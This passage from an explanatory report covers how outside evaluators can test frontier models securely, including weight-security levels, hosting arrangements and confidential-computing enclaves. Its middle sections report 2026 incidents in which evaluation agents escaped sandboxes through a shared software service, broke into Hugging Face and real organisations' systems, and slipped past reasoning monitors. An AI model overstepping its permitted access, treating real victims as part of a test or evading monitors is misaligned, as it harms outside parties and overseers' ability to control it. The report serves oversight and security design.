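| Weaponisation | Different levels of access for different evaluators | Vetting; prompt disclosure of dangerous capabilities to the developer |

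A hardware key is a small device that a user must have to log in, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Most of the list is standard practice at any careful company, and a host could introduce it quickly, with the exception of the enclaves. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, and evaluators share responsibility for most of the rest.

The paper's table of controls has no row for model manipulation, even though it is the characteristic danger of the access the paper rates highest. Sandboxed fine-tuning, listed under safety bypass, addresses part of this danger. A host could also forbid moving any weights from the evaluation cluster back to the developer's other systems, and check a cryptographic fingerprint of the original copy before and after each test.

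Some controls would interfere with the evaluation. Session logs and reviews of query patterns help detect theft, but a developer who reads them also sees the evaluator's private questions. The host could instead log who connected, which files they opened and how much data moved, but not the text of the prompts. This would catch large transfers but might miss a slow distillation attack, whose queries can look much like those in a benchmark. Developer and evaluator have to settle such points case by case, since Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for this kind of access.

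### A scale for grading the host

Evaluators and developers also need a way to judge how well a particular host protects weights. The usual scale has five security levels, each of which includes all the measures of the level below. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a testing company whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report.

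| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers; encrypted transfers; logs of sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
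| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on the output rate; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight layers |

A cluster for outside evaluators should reach at least SL3. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, and an evaluator who runs code next to the weights is an insider for security purposes. Yet two SL3 measures would interfere with testing. The host has to block potentially malicious queries and limit how many come from any one set of credentials, but a test of dangerous knowledge may consist of 40,000 malicious queries from one account. SL3 also requires code that touches the weights to offer only simple forms of access, which will hinder an evaluator who has a new way of reading activations.

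The output limit at SL4 is easier to work under. At one megabyte a second, a thief could copy out the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model in about 23 days, which is less than the four calendar weeks of a 20-business-day evaluation. At ten kilobytes a second, the theft would take more than six years, but evaluators could still send out a table of scores in moments.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements for AI data centres.

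Developers' current levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI. Recent company statements describe measures without giving a level. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights and that its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI says it is tightening control over access to weights. RAND's scale includes such measures, but outsiders can't tell from a partial list whether a company has reached SL3, because each level requires every measure on its own list and on those below. An evaluation host could do better by publishing an independent assessment.

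Even a good grade would cover only part of the danger, because RAND limited its study to the theft, copying and imitation of weights. A host could keep the weights safe and still run a test in which the model attacks someone else's computers.

### When the model gets out

In agent tests, the model chooses actions and a program carries them out in a sandbox. The tests that went wrong in 2026 were mostly cybersecurity exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Developers usually run such exercises with the public product's filters switched off.

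The largest incident began inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes that had no internet access but could fetch software from a shared internal service that did have access. The agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, mainly to look for solutions to their test. Around 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised channel, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026) of the outside investigation.

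The sandboxes were not actually separate, because they all depended on the same service. In any cluster that serves several evaluators, a shared package store, file system or job queue could likewise let a model escape or leak one evaluator's secret questions into another's test.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. The agents first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this activity around then, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not realise what it meant. The company rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials by 8 July, but the agents regained internet access the same day. By 19 July, when a security alert prompted the wider investigation, the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In this case the models themselves had the infrastructure access that RUSI's experts consider hardest to revoke. Axios'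 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

OpenAI had software that could monitor the agents' reasoning and raise an alarm, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI believes the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI improved the software with knowledge of this incident. The choice of tasks also contributed, because an agent that cannot succeed and has no acceptable way to give up will keep looking for other routes. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

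Outsiders have checked part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI for METR. However, OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The account of the missed warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster therefore relies mainly on what the company has said.

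Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All six took place in test environments built by Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, and nobody had checked it.

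In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

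Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random check of 1 per cent of the runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run. A letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest breach had gone undetected for roughly three months and that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught it. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, whose transcripts its first search had missed. It also involved an environment built by the same partner, and it dated from January, so the longest delay was greater than the letter had said.

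Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. When its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

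Both explanations matter to a cluster's designers. A closed connection would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic believes. The findings also complicate the problem of evaluation awareness, because a model that too readily believes it is being tested may treat real victims as part of the exercise.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during an AISI test. This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so checking that the connection was closed would not have helped. A test that requires the live internet needs limits on what the model may do there, and a person or system that can stop it.

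### The pause and the new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. Internal tests resumed after a short break, but external tests of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks", according to Reuters, which reported their resumption on 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that some high-risk training environments were still on hold. An accident in one contractor's environment therefore interrupted other outside testers' work, and a pause that long could use up all the time an evaluator has with a model before release.

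To resume, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default and can connect only to the interface through which it reaches the model. The evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- Under close human supervision, the model first tries to escape from the sandbox, ideally inside a second one, and reports any gap it finds.
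- The evaluator confirms that each task has a solution.
- The prompt says what the model may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction that stays valid if somebody misconfigures the network, whereas "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person when the model leaves the agreed scope, and ends the run.

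These rules are sensible, and each addresses a fault that contributed to one of the incidents. The monitor is the least certain to work. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

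### Network access for the test, isolation for the weights

Anthropic's rules are written for a setup in which the model and the sandbox run on separate sets of machines. A secure evaluation cluster may have to hold both, particularly if the evaluator wants to read activations while the model acts. Their requirements then conflict, because the weights are safest on a network with no outside connection, as at SL5, while a realistic agent test needs working websites and services, whether real or copied.

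One way to reconcile the two is to divide the cluster. The weights and activations stay in an isolated part, the model's tools run in another, and a single narrow link carries text between them. At 5,000 tokens a second and roughly four bytes a token, the link needs to carry only 20 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a thief would need more than three years to move two terabytes through it. The OpenAI incident suggests that the two parts should share nothing else, not even a service for installing software.

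This arrangement protects the weights much better than it protects everyone else. A link so slow that it would take years to copy the weights can still easily carry a stolen password or the commands for an attack on an outside server. If the tools can reach the live internet, the host has to rely on lists of permitted destinations and on monitors that stop a run in time. If they can reach only a simulated internet, outsiders are safer, but the test is only as realistic as the simulation. Anthropic uses a simulated or closed environment by default. It will consider live access for unreleased models case by case, depending on whether it can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its permitted limits.

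## Who hosts the evaluation, and what each host controls

The operator of an ordinary computer can read its memory, cut its network connection, edit its logs and switch it off. The choice of host therefore settles much of what the developer and evaluator would otherwise have to write into a contract. The host could be the developer, the evaluator, a third party such as a cloud company, or a government. The table assumes ordinary machines, without the protected hardware that could remove some of these powers.

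| | Developer's own systems | Evaluator's machines | Third party or commercial cloud | Government facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The developer alone | The evaluator has a copy | The host has a copy | The government has a copy |
| Who can read the test? | Developer and evaluator | The evaluator alone | Host and evaluator | The government, and any outside evaluator it admits |
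| Who can stop a run? | The developer | The evaluator | The host | The government |
| Who keeps the logs? | The developer | The evaluator | The host | The government |
| Who can confirm that the tested model is the deployed one? | Only the developer | Only the developer, which knows what it sent and what it serves | The host, if it also runs the public product; otherwise only the developer | Officials, if the law lets them inspect the developer's servers; otherwise only the developer |

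The last row is a weak point for every host. A host can take a cryptographic fingerprint of the file it tests, but to confirm that the public product runs the same file, someone would have to take a second fingerprint on the product's servers. Without one, an evaluator can send the same prompts to the tested model and the public product and compare the answers. If one refuses 20 per cent of prompts and the other 10 per cent, sending about 200 prompts to each gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A subtler substitution takes many more prompts to detect, and the product's filters can make the comparison less reliable.

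### Testing on the developer's systems

Outside teams usually test a closed model while it stays with the developer. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4 and lets the teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, the teams studied long autonomous tasks, deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory experiments, among other things.

This arrangement requires no new machines and exposes no weights, but the developer controls the schedule. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model but got four and had to narrow its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An evaluator can refuse such terms, but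 the developer may then release the model without that evaluator's test.

The fullest public record of what a developer controls as host comes from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In a critical summary of the terms, Goyal and colleagues write that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The report by Wijk and colleagues confirms all of this and adds details that make some terms look better and others worse.

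The investigators' visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Under the original plan, they would have seen little more than a fifth of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they eventually reviewed.

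The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. To check whether the last dataset was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Any evaluator who has to accept a host's selection of evidence could use a similar check, provided the host supplies two sets of records that should agree.

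Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had publicly proposed. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair, since impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating, but also convenient for the company. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The agreed period began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The Decoder reported that METR had wanted such investigations to trace root causes, which it acknowledged could take weeks or months.

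The investigators were not allowed to query the main model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators therefore could not restart the model from points in the old transcripts, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5.

OpenAI limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100. It also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. But it had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

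OpenAI also supplied the analysis software. Most transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators gave them to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits to run the model. An evaluator in a secure cluster should be able to bring a different model to analyse transcripts.

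### The promise of employee-level access

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices or systems for longer and with a wider brief. The idea had precedents before the summer of 2026. METR (2026) describes an exercise in which an outside researcher attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Anthropic received the resulting 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff received even a redacted version. With Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR also ran a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside those companies, and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

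On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

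Six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", which would let the evaluators watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. The evaluators are meant to attack the models, test the safeguards and assess whether the models pursue the aims their developers intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

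Accenture is an odd choice of independent evaluator because it does other business with Anthropic. It already had a multiyear partnership with Anthropic that included training 30,000 people on Claude, and it sells a security product that runs on Claude, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* points out. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what they meant by "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wrote that such organisations should not belong to a frontier developer, accept payment that depends on their findings, or have other significant commercial business with the developer, and Accenture plainly fails the last condition.

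The arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic said it would name more evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers. CNBC (2026) reported in October that Anthropic was also talking to METR and other non-profits, which planned to pilot parts of the approach with their own money.

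### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employee-level access is of little use to evaluators if employees are afraid to talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.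 He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing.

Wang gave a different account. She wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She also wrote that she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access. All three signed a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

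OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details, saying that employment matters are private. METR declined to comment.

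Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence, but the accounts overlap more than the tone of the exchange suggests. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal sources as saying that the company acted over confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni agree that their contacts with such organisations were the stated reason, but insist that they did nothing wrong. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the affair to break with METR, but METR was among the evaluators OpenAI signed up in November. He also feared that former colleagues would avoid outside evaluators, which is much harder to check.

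Whoever is right, an embedded programme needs written rules, agreed with the evaluator, on what employees may discuss and through which channels. Without them, a careful employee will say as little as possible.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* appeared on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research organisation, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of models. All four work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, and their access depends on what each assessment needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what that access can include: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff.

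METR will assess alignment and monitoring separately, with both assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful answers or actions. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies late in training. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings.

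Apollo has disclosed the most about its terms, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will examine four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers:

- training gave the models no incentive to do so;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally;
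- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. These terms are somewhat better than the August terms, which let OpenAI strike out anything non-public, although much depends on how broadly OpenAI defines "confidential". Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

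Several critics say none of this amounts to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot "much more restrictive" than Altman's promise. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

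The critics are right about the gap. A pre-approved list is the kind of written rule that might have prevented the October dispute, but it also lets the company see who is talking to whom. Employees also learn much of what they know from messages and chance remarks about things they would not have thought to ask for. An assessor with four claims to examine, a list of datasets and a list of approved colleagues can study those claims in depth but has little chance of discovering a problem outside them.

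### Depth, speed and dependence

Embedding is quick to set up. METR's investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and were on its premises the same evening. Nobody had to transfer weights, build a new interface or get a new cluster through a security review. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised the investigators' rate limit on the analysis model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

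Embedded evaluators can also study things that no test of a finished model reveals, such as which behaviour a training run rewarded or whether staff acted on a warning. Outsiders lacked this information about the failures of 2026. Even a perfect white-box test of OpenAI's model would not have revealed the warnings that the company missed in May.

An evaluator who works inside a developer depends on the company under examination. Wijk and colleagues write that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their investigation was short and they took no fee, so a paid evaluator working on site will feel this pressure more. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies,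 which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

The shortage of third-party evaluators is itself a problem. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, by CNBC's count, and Andrew Freedman of the policy group Fathom put the whole field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Apollo's team will spend 24 person-months on four claims about one company. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum with a few embedded evaluators who have deep access at one end, and many outside auditors who have less access but more independence at the other. Their experiments suggest that outside auditors could measure fairness gaps, but that activations help greatly in detecting lies, which for a closed model currently means working on the developer's systems.

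Embedding an assessor does not keep the test secret either, because OpenAI can read whatever the assessor enters on its machines. To keep a benchmark confidential, the developer and the evaluator need a different host or a different kind of machine.

### The evaluator's machines and government facilities

When the test runs on the evaluator's machines, the questions are safe, but the developer has to trust someone else with the weights. This arrangement is routine for open-weight models. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) calls it "trusted dataset owner", because readers have to trust the owner of the questions to run the evaluation correctly. With closed models, the evaluator would have to guard the weights as securely as the developer does. An organisation with 50 employees would struggle to reach even SL3 on RAND's security scale, let alone resist an attack by a state.

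A government could pay for better protection and get help from security agencies, which RAND thought SL5 would require. It could also base test questions on classified knowledge of weapons without showing them to a company. But the developer would have to let a state that regulates it, and may be one of its customers, hold its most valuable asset, the model weights. Several governments might demand the same of a company that sells worldwide, and each additional copy of the weights would increase the risk of a leak.

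The two best-known government testers are the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In a safety survey of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both and that third-party assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions proposed for release. Assessors don't need a copy of the weights for such access, because a developer can offer a checkpoint through its own interface. The survey dates from July 2025, so it is weak evidence of the terms on which either institute works now.

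In the incident that Britain's AISI reported in August 2026, its testers decided to give Mythos 5 internet access, so they controlled at least part of the environment in which the model acted. This does not show whose machines held the weights. Neither example shows that a state facility has held a closed frontier model, so the government column in the table describes how such a facility would work.

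### One host that receives both secrets

If a third party hosts the evaluation, the developer and evaluator might not have to trust each other. Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India included this option in TRUCE, an open-source platform for testing models on private questions. They wanted alternatives to the developer's interface because using it could leak test data. They cite a survey in which 42 per cent of the papers reviewed might have leaked data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through ordinary use of the models, about 4.7 million test items in all.

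Under the trusted-third-party option, the owner of the model and the owner of the questions first both agree to the test. The platform issues a digital certificate for that one evaluation, which lets the parties identify each other and encrypt what they send. The host then loads the model and the questions into the same virtual machine, where both are in readable form, and runs the test. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if the model's answer to question *i* matches the expected answer and 0 if it doesn't. With *t* questions, the accuracy is

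Acc = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₜ) / *t*

and this number goes to a public leaderboard. The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions.

The developer and the evaluator must now both rely entirely on the host. It must keep the model's weights and design from the evaluator and everyone else, and keep the evaluator's questions out of the developer's training data. Neither side can watch the evaluation, so both must trust the host to run the model it was given and report the true score. Both will also want their files deleted afterwards, and will have to take the host's word that they were. A thief who broke in would get both the model and the questions, and if several developers used the same host, a single break-in could expose all their models.

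Few organisations have both the security and the neutrality to host an evaluation. The large cloud companies have the machines and the security staff, and some developers already keep their weights with them. But Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google also develops Gemini, so a rival developer would hesitate to send any of them its weights in readable form. A new non-profit host could be neutral, but it would have to build its security from nothing, while a cloud company already has it.

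The timings in TRUCE weaken the case for relying on a trusted host. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, took 0.05298 seconds per question on the trusted host's ordinary H100 GPU. It took 0.05354 seconds, about 1 per cent longer, with the GPU's confidential mode on, which stops the host from reading the model or the questions. TRUCE comes from researchers at Microsoft, which sells confidential computing, and the test used only ten short samples and a model less than a hundredth the size of the largest ones. If the result holds at larger scale, letting the host read the model and the questions would save almost no time.

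## Protected hardware: how an enclave hides data and proves what it runs

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor divides the processor and memory among them, and whoever controls the hypervisor can read the data in every one. A secure enclave prevents this. In the two main designs for servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the enclave is a whole virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so the hypervisor can start and stop it but can't read the data inside.

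Encryption alone would not help an evaluator much, because the host could start an enclave containing a program that sends the questions to the developer. The processor therefore also produces a signed report identifying the software the enclave started with.

### From the factory to shutdown

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead of the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, describes AMD's version in detail. Intel's version differs mainly in how it manages keys. AMD uses a small separate processor on the chip for this, while on Intel's chips the CPU generates the memory keys itself, according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026).

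AMD burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture. A small processor in the chip, which AMD calls the Secure Processor, derives a private signing key from them. AMD publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine AMD chip.

When an enclave starts, the Secure Processor generates a random encryption key for it, so even two enclaves that start with identical software get different keys. The chip encrypts everything it writes to the enclave's memory and decrypts it when reading it back, and the key never leaves the chip in readable form. A hostile hypervisor could still try to replace a page with an older encrypted copy, so the chip keeps a table of who owns each page and raises an error if it finds a mismatch.

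**The measurement.** As the starting software loads, the Secure Processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the input changes at all. It does this page by page:

*d*ₙ = SHA-384(*d*ₙ₋₁, SHA-384(page *n*), address, page type, permissions)

Here *d*ₙ is the fingerprint after page *n*, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Because each fingerprint is computed from the previous one, changing one byte or the page order changes the final value. The measurement typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, the core of its operating system and its startup settings. It does not cover anything the enclave loads later. To extend the measurement to later software, each layer has to hash the next one before handing over control. Trask and colleagues describe such a chain, running up to the evaluation program.

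The enclave then requests an attestation report of about one kilobyte from the Secure Processor. The report contains the final fingerprint, the firmware versions, some security settings and 64 bytes that the enclave can set to any value. The Secure Processor signs the whole report.

The developer and the evaluator each verify the report themselves. They check the signature and AMD's certificates, make sure that debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough, and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect.

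Each user also sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that has never been used before, and the enclave includes it in the 64 bytes so that the user can tell the report is new. Without the nonce, a host could save a genuine report from an enclave running the expected code and present it later while running something else, and the signature would still be valid.

The same 64 bytes tie the report to the connection. The enclave creates a pair of communication keys when it starts and puts a hash of the public one in the report. The user then knows that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, and that the host isn't passing on someone else's report while reading the traffic. (A hash can combine several items, so 64 bytes are enough for the nonce and the key.)

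**Release and shutdown.** The two sides wait until this point to send in the weights and the questions. After the test, the enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key, so any data left in memory is unreadable.

### A fingerprint needs something to match

A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. Even if the enclave's software is public and the evaluator has read every line, the evaluator still needs to know that this source code, and not a modified version, produced the fingerprint in the report. The evaluator can compile the source and compare fingerprints, but a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, and therefore different fingerprints, because the compiler adds a timestamp or uses a newer version of some library.

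A reproducible build removes such differences, so everyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. Trask and colleagues point out that only one person needs to rebuild the software and publish a mismatch to expose a substitution. Their test of a Gemini model fell short of this standard because outsiders could not reproduce individual builds of Google's operating system for the enclave, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

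Only the chipmaker can rebuild the microcode (low-level instructions that control the processor) and the Secure Processor's firmware, because both are closed-source. Users therefore have to trust AMD or Intel for these layers, and Nvidia too if they use a GPU. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because users already rely on the chipmaker to sign the attestation, and because everyone who uses the hardware gets the same firmware, so a host can't use it to target one evaluator. This is a fair argument about hosts, but it is less reassuring to an evaluator who worries that a government could pressure the chipmaker.

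### How a GPU joins

GPUs are separate devices with their own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Nvidia extends the enclave to them. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own signed report, which the user checks together with the CPU's. The GPU releases the session keys only after these checks succeed.

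From then on, the CPU and GPU encrypt everything they send each other, including the weights, the inputs, the answers and the commands that tell the GPU what to compute. The driver places an encrypted copy in a shared buffer outside the enclave's private memory, and the GPU collects and decrypts it. If several GPUs in one machine work on the same model, they also encrypt the traffic among themselves.

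Confidential mode also switches off the GPU's fine-grained timers and most profiling tools, because they could reveal what the protected program is doing. This makes it harder for an evaluator to find out why their new code for reading activations is slow.

### How much slower it is

Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5 per cent, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia post and did not measure it in their test. Several teams have since published their own measurements, though most of these teams have some commercial interest in the technology.

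*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) comes mainly from Phala Network, which offers tools for running software in enclaves. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) comes from the University of Murcia and IBM. The most useful test for this purpose is in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The test ran on the same type of Google cloud machine as the Gemini test.

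| Measured by | Hardware and task | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Nvidia's H100 generation, typical questions | Under 7%; almost none for larger models |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, models with 7 and 30 billion weights | 15% and 17.5% of throughput |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, several models swapped in and out | 31 to 41% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 (a newer GPU), standard software, 8 billion weights | 34 to 39% of throughput |
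| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software, 72 billion weights | About 1% in most tests; 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s in one machine, training | 10 to 13% |

All percentages in the table are calculated by dividing by the normal speed. Those for Wang and colleagues and for Martínez Ibarra and colleagues differ from the published figures because those teams divided by the speed in confidential mode.

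Why do the results range from 1 per cent to around 40? Asad and Grunseid traced most of the cost to communication with the GPU. The computing itself is hardly any slower. Each command from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, so

extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 µs

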